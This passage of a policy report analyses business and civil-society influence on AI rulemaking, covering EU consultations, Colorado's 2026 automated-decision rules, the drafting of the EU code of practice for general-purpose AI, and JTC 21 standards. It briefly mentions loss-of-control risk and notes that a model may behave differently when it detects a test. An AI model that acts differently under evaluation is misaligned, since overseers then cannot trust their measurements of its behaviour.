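All of these studies face the problem that an agency may do what a commenter asks for reasons of its own. Suppose an agency's staff have already decided to drop a monthly reporting duty from an AI rule. Fifty companies then comment, 40 of them ask the agency to drop the duty, and it does. A study that compares requests with results would record a complete success for the 40 companies, although their comments changed nothing.

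The study could just as easily miss influence. Suppose an AI company privately tells the agency it will sue over monthly reports, and the agency proposes quarterly ones instead. The company then has no reason to comment, and the final rule matches the proposal. The study would record no influence, even though the company got what it wanted before the public saw a draft. The company may not need to make the threat, because officials can often guess which firms will sue.

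The first error exaggerates the influence of commenters, and the second hides the influence of the strongest ones. We have no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. Yackee and Yackee would have found the same result if agencies had already agreed with business on most of these rules. The best evidence comes from cases where an agency admitted that it was undecided, or where researchers can compare drafts from before and after each round of comments.

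### Who takes part in AI consultations

The largest consultation on the future AI Act covered a White Paper that set out options for regulation. It ran from February to June 2020, a year before the Commission proposed the law. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023) analysed the answers in *AI Regulation in the European Union*. They excluded unidentified respondents, private citizens and organisations outside the EU, which left 505 of the 1,216 contributions. They averaged each respondent's answers, on a scale from 1 to 5, to six questions about concerns and six about mandatory requirements.

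| Respondents | Share of the 505 | Concern about AI | Support for strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and business associations | 39.8% | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| NGOs and consumer organisations | 21.6% | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Academic and research institutions | 16.8% | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 21.8% | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were the largest group of respondents but not a majority, and technology companies made up only about a tenth of the sample. Businesses were less worried than other respondents and wanted lighter rules, but on average they still rated the mandatory requirements as important. The gap between businesses and other respondents was wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector. Tallberg and colleagues measured what respondents wanted but did not test whether the Commission followed any of their preferences. The consultation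 came before the Act, so it shows which groups took an interest but not how the rules changed in implementation.

The Commission's own advisers were a much less balanced group. In 2018 it set up a group to write ethical guidelines for AI, and 37 of the group's 56 experts represented the technology industry, according to *Innovation or irrelevance* by SOMO, a Dutch research organisation that campaigns against corporate power. SOMO argues that the group's make-up led the Commission to regulate AI through product-safety law and leave the details to standards bodies. This causal claim is less well supported than the count, because the EU had regulated machinery, toys and medical devices this way for decades, and the Commission might have chosen the same model with different advisers.

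SOMO also reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million in total lobbying on EU technology rules in 2025. The same companies had opposed two earlier laws on digital markets and online platforms. Both laws passed, but SOMO, which is hostile to the companies, says they won concessions, including the removal of a full ban on advertising based on tracking users.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei et al., 2024) reports interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which questions policymakers consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, which includes ordinary lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. The experts feared that company influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured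 some policy goals at the expense of others. The last fear is close to the hypothesis about catastrophe provisions, but is not specific about which goals would suffer. The interviews are a good guide to where companies might exert influence, but they record the opinions of only 17 people and cannot show how often that influence changes a rule.

### The Colorado rules of 2026

In May 2026, Colorado replaced a 2024 AI law with the narrower Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, which covers software that scores, ranks or classifies people for decisions in areas such as jobs, loans and housing. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI act* (2026) explains that the legislature itself dropped the older law's risk-management programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care. These requirements were therefore lost through legislation rather than drift in implementation.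 The state's attorney general then had until 1 January 2027 to write rules for what remained and for a new law on chatbots.

Outsiders had several chances to influence the text. The Colorado Department of Law (2026), which the attorney general heads, took informal comments until 13 July, before it had published a draft. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Pre-Rulemaking Informal Input* (2026) is dated that day. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, commented the same day with two other advocacy groups and asked the department to close loopholes in the statute. The department published its proposal on 11 August and invited comments by 4 September for use in a revised draft, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. It published the revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October.

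The most contested question was when software "materially influences" a decision, because the Act applies only if it does. In August the department proposed two standards and asked the public which to adopt, as Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) reported. Under both, the department would presume influence if a decision-maker saw a person's score and the decision matched it, but the company could try to prove otherwise.

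In October the department chose the second standard, which the Chamber supports. It kept the presumption but listed kinds of evidence a company could use to rebut it, such as an independent review of the file. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on the Chamber's behalf that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. It would still apply to a loan officer who reads the whole file and independently reaches the same conclusion as the software. The argument for keeping the presumption is that only the company knows how the officer decided, and any officer can claim to have ignored a score.

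Under the October draft, the presumption would apply to a promotion tool that scores candidates even if the manager also interviews all of them and reads their files, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026). The article lists the presumption among the draft's changes, but the August proposal already contained it. Such mistakes can lead researchers who study influence on rulemaking to attribute to one round of comments a decision that the agency had made earlier.

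Businesses also wanted more time, and the Chamber asked for at least 12 months between publication of the final rules and the date companies had to start complying. The department offered only a statement that the attorney general would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw pointed out that such a statement does not bind the attorney general later. If the attorney general follows it, it could still weaken the law considerably for a while without any change to the text.

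The October draft may have gone further than the statute in one respect. The Act requires companies to disclose the "types, categories, and sources" of the personal data they used, and the draft required them to name each source, including individual data brokers. Crenshaw called this infeasible and argued that disclosing categories of sources should be enough. But the word "sources" in the Act arguably supports the department. If so, the draft only made an existing duty more precise.

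Colorado's October hearing drew industry groups, consumer advocates and individuals, and the two drafts had attracted hundreds of comments, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026), which gives no breakdown by sector. At the hearing, business groups from technology, banking and other industries pressed for changes and more time to comply, Grande (2026) reported in *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. EPIC called the proposed rules a positive step but testified that many of them would let companies avoid responsibility for the harm their software causes.

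The department adopted final rules in November. Under them, software may count as materially influencing a decision if the person responsible merely reviews its output, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026). The starting date remained 1 January 2027. The rules expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection and specify when a company may decline a request for human review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*.

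Business therefore won useful concessions on evidence but did not get the delay it asked for, and the law still applied broadly. The choice between the two standards is the decision business most likely influenced, because the department had said publicly that it was undecided. But the staff may have had an unpublished preference, or commenters other than the Chamber may have persuaded them.

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, may yet have more effect than all the commenters because it has challenged the Act in federal court. It had 28 days after the rules were adopted to ask for an injunction. Under a court order, the attorney general cannot enforce the Act until 14 days after the court rules on that motion, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026).

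### Comments on catastrophic risk

Colorado's Act protects people from unfair or unexplained decisions and contains no catastrophe provisions. Studying it can therefore show whether rulemaking shifts rules in favor of business, but not whether catastrophe provisions fare worse than others.

Neither Tallberg and colleagues' EU data nor the accounts of the Colorado hearing show how many participants raised catastrophic risk. One White Paper question was whether AI might endanger safety. A carmaker worried about faulty brakes and a researcher worried about losing control of an advanced system could both have answered 5. To produce a useful count, researchers would have to classify the written answers by the harm they describe and record whether each respondent asked for a specific change to the text. A consultation on frontier models would be a better source than the White Paper, which predates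 ChatGPT by more than two years. California's working group on frontier AI held one on its draft report in spring 2025.

Without such a count, nobody can say whether people concerned about catastrophe lose in rulemaking because agencies ignore them or because too few of them take part.

### Headcount, money, information and access

Headcount is the worst predictor of influence among the four measures of a constituency's size. The Volcker letters and the net neutrality comments both show that large numbers are a poor guide to the result. Money is a better predictor, though the evidence is mixed. Carpenter and his co-authors found that it is associated with both participation and success, but Dwidar found no such advantage for richer coalitions. Money seems to help mainly when an organisation uses it to pay for legal and technical work.

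Technical information is the best predictor of what changes between a proposal and a final rule. This is consistent with Carpenter's findings and with Dwidar's explanation of her own, and agencies can use such information to defend their rules in court. Access probably matters more for what goes into the proposal. The evidence for this is weaker, since few agencies publish their early drafts, and the Volcker case shows that even a large advantage in access does not guarantee a group the result it wants.

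People concerned about catastrophic risk are few, and they have far less money than the companies they want to regulate. This matters less if information influences agencies more than numbers or money do, because many of them are technical researchers who can write the kind of comment that agencies use. But companies own some of the most useful information about their frontier models, such as the results of internal safety tests. An agency that cannot demand those results, or cannot check them, will have to rely on the company's account of what a rule would cost and prevent.

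## How the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI changed from draft to draft

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a useful case for studying influence because much of its drafting was public. Independent experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, invited comments on each, and added notes explaining many of their changes. The final text came out in July 2025.

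The code's Safety and Security chapter sets out one way to comply with Article 55. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks and accidents, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation. The first two drafts also listed large-scale discrimination, but the drafters removed it from the list in the third. This is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts, since they removed a risk to rights while most of the catastrophic risks stayed on the list.

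### The Act's definition of systemic risk

The Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could cause a type of harm listed in the definition, such as harm to fundamental rights. It must be able to spread at scale through products that other firms build on the models.

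Recital 110 of the Act lists examples of systemic risks without ranking them. (Recitals help courts and officials interpret a law but create no duties of their own.) The examples include major accidents, easier access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, problems with controlling models, and models that copy themselves or train other models. They also include harmful bias and discrimination, disinformation, and harm to privacy.

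The drafters could therefore find support in the Act both for listing discrimination and for leaving it out. If "specific to" means that only the most advanced models can cause a harm, discrimination falls outside the definition, since a hiring tool built on a small, old model can also reject applicants because of their ethnicity. Discrimination may fall inside the definition if the phrase means that the most advanced models make the harm much worse, for instance because thousands of employers rely on the same one.

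### Who wrote the code

The AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the code. It looked for expertise, independence (including having no financial interests), and a mix of genders and countries. One working group covered transparency and copyright, and three covered systemic risk. The chairs of those three were Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher in Vienna; Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has often warned about loss of control; and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament known for her work on digital rights.

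More than 1,000 stakeholders took part, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 427 written submissions to an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The chairs also met representatives of the member states and of Parliament.

The chairs held separate workshops for the companies that provide the models. This made practical sense because these companies know how their own tests work and would have to carry out the commitments. But in a closed workshop, a company can argue against a clause without a rights organisation there to respond.

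The schedule was tight. The chairs began in October 2024 and missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 for a finished code by about ten weeks. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* warned that some passages were unchanged only because the chairs had not yet got to them. Participants had less than three weeks in March to comment on the third draft.

### Six risks in four texts

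The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six systemic risks. The table shows what happened to each one between that draft and the final text.

| Risk | First draft (November 2024) | Second draft (December 2024) | Third draft (March 2025) | Final text (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Listed | Listed | Listed, with accidents added | Always assessed |
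| Cyber offence | Listed | Listed, for large and sophisticated attacks | Listed | Always assessed |
| Loss of control | Listed | Listed as "loss of human oversight" | Listed under its old name | Always assessed |
| Automated AI research | Listed separately | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | A possible cause of loss of control |
| Manipulation | Listed, together with disinformation | Listed as large-scale, harmful manipulation | Listed as harmful manipulation | Always assessed |
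| Large-scale discrimination | Listed | Listed, without intentional misuse | Among other risks for "potential consideration" | An example to consider case by case |

The drafts' treatment of CBRN risks, cyber offence and loss of control changed little. The chairs renamed loss of control in the second draft and restored the original name in the third, after stakeholders told them the original was clearer.

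Automated AI research became less prominent as a catastrophic risk between the first draft and the final text. The concern in the first draft was that models doing AI research could greatly speed up AI development, with unpredictable results. The final text mentions a model's ability to create or improve other models only as one way humans might lose control. If a model doubled the speed of a company's research but remained entirely obedient, a separate entry for automated research would have required the company to assess the effects of that speed. The final text does not clearly require this.

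Manipulation is harder to classify. Manipulating individuals harms their rights, but the final text concentrates on models that distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It still mentions fundamental rights and the exploitation of people because of protected characteristics, such as ethnicity or disability. The first draft listed disinformation in the same entry as manipulation. The third draft renamed it "false content" and moved it to the list of other risks.

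In the second draft, the chairs kept discrimination on the main list of risks but limited the entry to illegal discrimination that arises from a model's own tendencies, excluding intentional misuse and lawful expression. In the third draft, they moved it to an appendix of other risks, alongside privacy, freedom of expression, the environment and the stability of the financial system.

The code's requirements on privacy became firmer between the first draft and the final text, while the duty to assess discrimination became weaker. Privacy was never on the main list, and the first draft stated only that companies "may" consider it. Under the final text, companies must draw on both privacy and non-discrimination when they look for further risks.

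### The two-part procedure in the final text

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, set out how a company decides which risks to assess:

1. It compiles a list of risks that its model could pose, working from five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must take account of past incidents, of evidence about similar models and of relevant information from the AI Office.
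2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk on the list.
3. It decides which of these risks are systemic.
4. It adds the four specified risks, whatever it concluded in the earlier steps.

The second step relies on two sets of characteristics. The "essential" ones repeat the Act's three conditions. The "contributing" ones include whether the harm grows with a model's capabilities or reach, whether it could happen fast or set off chain reactions, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a few people could cause it. Most of these fit a cyberattack better than biased hiring, whose harm tends to build up slowly over many small decisions.

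A company has nearly the same duties for a risk identified by either route. It must develop scenarios of how the harm might happen, test the model with methods that are at least state of the art, estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and keep monitoring after release. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

The one remaining difference is that for the four specified risks, the company must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, while for any other risk it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

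If a company's new model gives lower marks to job applications from people with foreign names, the company has to put discrimination on its initial list. If it then finds the same bias in much weaker models, it can conclude that the problem is not specific to high-impact capabilities and explain why in its report to the AI Office. Its duty under this chapter to assess discrimination ends there, unless the Office disagrees. But even if the company is sure that its model is useless for making weapons, it still has to write a CBRN scenario, run tests and define tiers.

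In both cases the company sets its own standard for acceptable risk, although it has to justify it to the AI Office. The code therefore fixes no limit on how dangerous a model may be, even for the risks that must always be assessed.

### Changes inside the catastrophe provisions

The four specified risks stayed on the main list, but several of the commitments meant to control them became weaker. Some of the weakening came in the third draft, which also moved discrimination off that list, and some came only in the final text.

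The second draft contained sample performance indicators, such as the percentage of risk tiers for which a company had described safety measures, with a target of 100 per cent. The chairs dropped all of them in the third draft and said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. LexisNexis (2025) described the change as a shift from prescriptive rules to a focus on results. The indicators mostly measured whether paperwork was complete, and a company with poor safety measures could have met them, so their removal was probably a small loss.

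The changes to risk tiers were more serious. In the second draft, the chairs wanted companies to define tiers, where possible, on a fixed scale so that they could be compared across companies. They removed the scale in the third draft because it conflicted with letting companies define tiers in different ways. Without a common scale, the AI Office cannot easily tell whether one company's "high" risk of a cyberattack is the same as another's "moderate" risk.

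The third draft still required companies to define, for each of the four risks, at least one tier at which the risk would be unacceptable, particularly without adequate safeguards. The final text requires only a tier that the model has not yet reached and an explanation of how the tiers keep the risk acceptable. A good explanation might have the same effect, but a company no longer has to name in advance the point at which it would stop.

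Public disclosure also shrank. Under the second draft, companies would have published their safety frameworks and their reports on each model, with redactions. In the third draft, the chairs noted that this was already common practice in the industry, but they limited it to cases where publication was necessary to assess or mitigate risk, "to better align with the AI Act". Under the final text, companies publish only summaries, and only when that condition is met. The AI Office still receives the full reports, except for anything that national security law protects, so it is mainly journalists, researchers and the public who lose access.

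The third draft contained a commitment not to retaliate against workers who give the AI Office information about systemic risks. The final text instead lists non-retaliation as one of several examples of a "healthy risk culture". The EU's whistleblower directive still applies, but stakeholders had told the chairs that it did not cover providers with fewer than 50 employees. The chairs had written the separate commitment partly to fill that gap.

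The third draft also included a request that companies consider notifying the AI Office of powerful models that they used heavily in-house but did not plan to sell in the EU. The final text does not include it. The omission matters for loss of control, because a company may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it.

The changes to external evaluation were more mixed. The first draft called for qualified third parties to validate key results, especially for the most severe risks. The final text requires independent external evaluators to test for each systemic risk, with two exceptions. A company can skip external evaluation if its model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already passed the process. It can also do so if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

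The second exception could become a loophole. The code suggests a public call open for 20 business days as one way to search for evaluators. A company that offered unattractive terms in its call might find nobody suitable and go ahead without outside testing. But under the code, evaluators should also get adequate access to the model, computing resources and time, with 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations. Article 55 does not mention external evaluators, so the code goes further than the statute even with its exceptions.

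Some provisions on catastrophic risk became stronger. After release, companies must give independent evaluators free access to a model, including the version with the fewest safety measures, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe. Companies normally may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

The chairs also extended how long companies must keep records of serious incidents, from 12 months in the second draft to 36 months in the third and five years in the final text. In the third draft they dropped a fixed six-month cycle of re-evaluation, but the final text includes a similar rule that companies must produce a new report on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions.

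The code also kept fundamental rights in its rules on incident reporting. If a model's involvement leads to a breach of EU law protecting those rights, the company must report it within 15 days, compared with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A company that decided in advance that discrimination was not a systemic risk could therefore still have to report a serious case of it.

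### The chairs' reasons and the rights groups' reply

The chairs gave two reasons for shortening the main list. They wanted it to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and they found that other rules dealt better with some of the removed risks. They cited the Act's own rules on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. They stressed that they considered the removed risks serious.

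The reference to other laws is reasonable for biased hiring, which the Act's high-risk chapter covers. The firm that builds a hiring tool can test it on realistic job applications, while a model provider often cannot know which employers will use its model or how. But legislators have since postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027. The chairs could not have taken this delay into account in March 2025, but it means that the duties they expected to cover biased hiring do not yet apply.

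A week after the third draft appeared, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, responded with *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). The paper pointed out that the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly covers fundamental rights and that Recital 110 names discrimination and harm to privacy. On this view, the legislature had already decided that such risks could be systemic, and the drafters had no authority to make assessing them optional.

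Later that month, civil society organisations raised two further objections in a joint letter published by CDT (2025). They argued that the draft treated rights as background information instead of telling companies where to begin investigating, which made the code unfit as a model for later standards. They also argued that the draft departed from the international consensus, including a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI that Bengio had chaired.

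The signatories of the letter were right that companies must consider the risk of discrimination. Their argument is weaker if they meant that every company must always assess it in full. The definition mentions fundamental rights, but it also requires a risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and a recital cannot remove a condition in the Act itself.

The chairs met some of these objections in the final text. Under the third draft, companies were to consider the appendix of other risks "as appropriate". In the final text, risks to fundamental rights are one of the five types from which every company must compile its list of risks. The final text also adds capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the possible sources of systemic risk. But the chairs did not restore discrimination to the risks that companies must always assess.

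### Why discrimination left the list

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence on politics, blame lobbying. They found that Google and Microsoft had used identical wording to argue against the discrimination item. They also criticised the separate workshops as privileged access for companies and complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies. The complaint does not show that the Commission broke any rule.

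Identical wording is good evidence that the two companies coordinated or copied from a common source, and that both wanted the item removed. It is much weaker evidence that the companies caused the removal. The chairs may have reached the same view independently, and any phrase about "high-impact capabilities" that both the chairs and the companies used could have come from the Act.

Part of the pattern is consistent with the companies' interests. By early 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had policies for testing their models for dangerous capabilities, including help with weapons. None of these policies treated discrimination in the same way. A list limited to catastrophic risks would have required little extra work from these companies, while adding discrimination would have required new work and perhaps exposed them to new complaints.

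But the list differs in places from what the companies were already doing. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its own framework in April 2025, while the chairs kept manipulation in the code three months later. The chairs also removed the separate entry for automated AI research, although the companies' policies covered it.

Many companies had signed the code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, which signed it in full. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and declined the chapters on transparency and copyright. This suggests that xAI, at least, found the provisions on catastrophic risk easier to accept than the rest of the code. The companies signed after the discrimination item had been removed, so we cannot tell whether any of them would have refused to sign because of it.

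The chairs' expertise is another possible explanation. Bengio is one of the best-known scientists to warn of catastrophe from AI, and several of the vice-chairs had worked on the governance of frontier models. They may have influenced the choice of contributing characteristics, such as speed and irreversibility, which are not in the Act's definition and fit sudden disasters better than gradual unfairness. Specialists in discrimination law might have chosen different characteristics.

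However, the same people wrote all the drafts. Their expertise may explain why they never seriously considered removing CBRN risks, but it cannot easily explain why they listed discrimination in December and removed it in March. They rewrote the discrimination entry for the second draft in December, so they had not simply overlooked it.

The Act's wording gave the chairs a legal reason for the change, but it does not explain what prompted it either, since the wording stayed the same between the drafts. In the second draft, the chairs already named specificity to high-impact capabilities as one of their criteria but still listed discrimination. By March they must have been applying the criterion more strictly.

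The chairs had been openly undecided about what the list of systemic risks should cover, which left room for outsiders to influence them. In the first draft, they asked what criteria should define a systemic risk and which risks they should add. In a note in the second draft, the AI Office suggested that the list might belong in official guidelines instead, because the definition of systemic risk has to be the same for all providers, including those that do not sign the code.

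Ease of measurement is the least convincing of the four explanations. The second draft's criteria included whether a model provider could assess a risk and whether anyone had shown how, but the chairs removed these practical criteria from the third draft, so they did not use them to justify the shorter list. Researchers had also been publishing tests for bias in language models for years, and these tests are cheap to run. Loss of control is much harder to measure, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. If ease of measurement had determined the list, loss of control should have been the first item removed.

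A narrower version of the argument is more plausible. A provider can measure a model's bias in the laboratory but may not be able to measure how much illegal discrimination the model causes, because that depends on who uses it and for what. But this is also true of manipulation to some extent, and manipulation stayed.

The political climate also changed between the second and third drafts. In February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance attacked excessive regulation of AI at a summit in Paris, and the Commission was promising to simplify its digital rules. This may help explain why the third draft loosened several other commitments, including some on catastrophic risk.

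Most likely, the chairs came under general pressure to shorten the code, and discrimination was the easiest of the six items to remove because they could cite the Act's wording as a respectable legal reason. Companies probably added to that pressure, but the published evidence does not show how much. Minutes of the provider workshops, or drafts from between January and March 2025, would be far better evidence than the submissions alone.

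### Grades on the five-step scale

The table grades each provision as of October 2026, first against the Act and then against the earlier drafts. A grade of 1 means the provision was strengthened, 2 that it was kept and made operative, 3 that it is conditional or optional, 4 that it has not been applied, and 5 that it was dropped.

| Provision | Against the Act | Against the earlier drafts |
|---|---|---|
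| CBRN | 2 | 2 |
| Cyber offence | 2 | 2 |
| Loss of control | 2 | 2 |
| Automated AI research | 2, within loss of control | 3, no separate entry |
| Manipulation | 2 | 2, without disinformation |
| Large-scale discrimination | 3 | 3 |
| External evaluation | 1, with two exceptions | 2, with two exceptions |
| Performance indicators | Not in the Act | 5 |
| Public disclosure | 1, where necessary | 3 |
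| Protection of whistleblowers | Unaffected | 3 |
| Records of serious incidents | 1 | 1 |

The grade for discrimination when the code is compared with the Act is debatable. The Act's definition of systemic risk already made every such risk depend on high-impact capabilities, so part of the condition comes from the legislature. Someone who reads the definition narrowly could give discrimination a 2, arguing that the code only spells out how a company should apply the Act's own test.

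Of the first draft's four catastrophe entries, only automated AI research was weakened (25 per cent). Of the two rights entries, discrimination was weakened and manipulation was not (50 per cent). With only six entries, a single decision about how to classify one can widen or reverse the gap. If large-scale manipulation were classed as a catastrophe risk, the rates would be 20 per cent for catastrophe and 100 per cent for rights.

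The commitments on performance indicators, disclosure and whistleblowers cover every systemic risk that a company identifies, so weakening them can affect both catastrophic risks and discrimination. In practice it probably affects catastrophic risks more, since they make up three of the four risks that companies must always assess. Catastrophic risks therefore fared better than discrimination in staying on the list, but the commitments that apply to them became weaker in several respects.

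All these grades apply only to companies that signed the chapter, which Meta did not. If Meta offered a model in the systemic-risk class, the AI Office would have to apply the Act's definition of systemic risk directly, without the chairs' list of four, to decide whether an assessment that ignored discrimination was adequate.

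## Technical standards and numerical thresholds set after the law

The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell high-risk AI systems to reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable" level, but does not define acceptable. South Korea's AI Basic Act requires safety measures for AI systems trained with more than a certain amount of computing, but leaves the amount to a government decree. Until the definition or number is set, nobody can tell exactly what the duty requires or whom it binds. Standards bodies do much of this work in the EU, and a ministry does it in Korea.

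### How JTC 21 writes a standard

CEN and CENELEC are private European organisations whose members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. In 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. A harmonised standard for the AI Act normally goes through five steps:

1. The Commission requests the standard. It sent its first request in 2023 and an amended one in 2025.
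2. Experts in one of JTC 21's working groups write a draft.
3. The draft goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment and the national bodies vote. To pass, it needs the support of enough national bodies, and these must also represent enough of the population.
4. The national bodies hold a second, formal vote on the revised text.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, and the Commission assesses it. The presumption of compliance takes effect only once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

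Experts join through a national body, which charges a membership fee. A company with offices in several countries can join several of these bodies, as Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) explains. In the working groups, experts speak for themselves and their employers. Only the national delegations vote, and a committee in each country decides how its delegation will vote. Four EU-funded organisations represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment, but they have no vote. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that seven of its officials also attend without a vote.

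The draft standards cover most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems: risk management, data quality, bias, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity and quality management. Harmonised standards used to deal with the properties of physical products, such as how easily a toy catches fire. The AI Act is the first EU law to use them to show compliance with fundamental rights.

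This is difficult because standards usually prescribe a process. A standard on bias can tell a company to check its data in a certain way and record the results. A company that completes every step may still sell a hiring tool that rejects too many disabled applicants. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that the focus on process tends to make outcomes harder to enforce.

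### Two counts of the committee

JTC 21 does not publish a list of its members. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who appeared to take part.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55 per cent. More than half of the company representatives came from European firms, but most of those firms had only one representative, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four.

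The Commission, by contrast, says that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts in a survey JTC 21 ran of its own participants in spring 2025. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, reports that the survey received 146 answers from 195 eligible participants and warns that the answers may not be representative.

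The two counts may differ mainly in how they classify consultants. If the survey let consultants call themselves independent, both majorities could be correct, because companies alone made up 38 per cent of Corporate Europe Observatory's sample. Whether a consultant counts as industry depends on who pays for the work, and consultants on the committee do not have to disclose their clients.

The make-up of the national committees affects the votes more, and the imbalance is clearer there. Corporate Europe Observatory found that two of the 89 members of the British committee came from civil society, and that 30 of the 52 listed members of the Dutch committee came from industry. Large companies can also repeat an argument in several countries. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager.

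### Industry expertise and the definition of risk

The Commission considers it reasonable for industry to play a central role in writing the standards, because turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes people who know how the systems work, and because private companies are the standards' main users. It rejected a proposal to apply the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups. Those rules would exclude every company that provides AI systems, and the committee would lose much of its technical knowledge.

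In a dispute over quality management, large technology companies pushed for Europe to use an existing international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, a participant told Corporate Europe Observatory. That standard deals with risk to the organisation, while the AI Act is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

Suppose a bank's software wrongly refuses loans to 2 per cent of creditworthy applicants, most of them from one ethnic minority. If risk means risk to the bank, the harm is a little lost interest, which the bank can weigh against the cost of fixing the software. The harm is discrimination against the applicants if risk means risk to people, and the money the bank saves by not fixing the software does not offset it. The Act's duty to manage risk would have the same wording under either definition.

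The Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, and JTC 21 wrote a separate European standard. An organisation for small businesses leads the working group responsible for it. Relying on industry expertise therefore did not prevent a result that large companies had opposed, at least while the Commission was checking the work. But the dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies wanted such delays, but offered no proof.

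The need for expertise also doesn't justify keeping the committee's membership and minutes secret. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman wrote in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that transparency remained an important unresolved issue. Because researchers can't follow a JTC 21 standard from one published draft to the next, as they could with the code of practice, they have much less evidence about who got which clause included.

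### Late standards and a faster procedure

The Commission wanted the standards in 2025. By that autumn it was calling them "long-overdue", according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. In October CEN and CENELEC decided that a draft could skip the formal vote if it passed the public enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure.

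The faster procedure disadvantages groups that rely on comments because they have no vote. If a draft passes the enquiry and skips the formal vote, JTC 21 deals with the comments in the next version of the standard. A loophole that a union finds during the enquiry may therefore remain in the published standard.

The first draft to reach the enquiry covered quality management, and it failed in January 2026. Too few national bodies voted for it, those in favour represented too little of the population, and it drew 1,288 comments. The failure shows that the national bodies do not approve every draft, but without knowing how each body voted and why, we can't tell whether they found this one too strict, too weak or badly written.

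By July, CEN and CENELEC had published the quality management standard, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité. The standards on risk management, bias, data, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity were still under development. The Commission said in February that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. The delay left companies without the easiest way to comply with the high-risk duties. It did not change the text of those duties, but legislators have since postponed them.

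### Systemic risk and the committee

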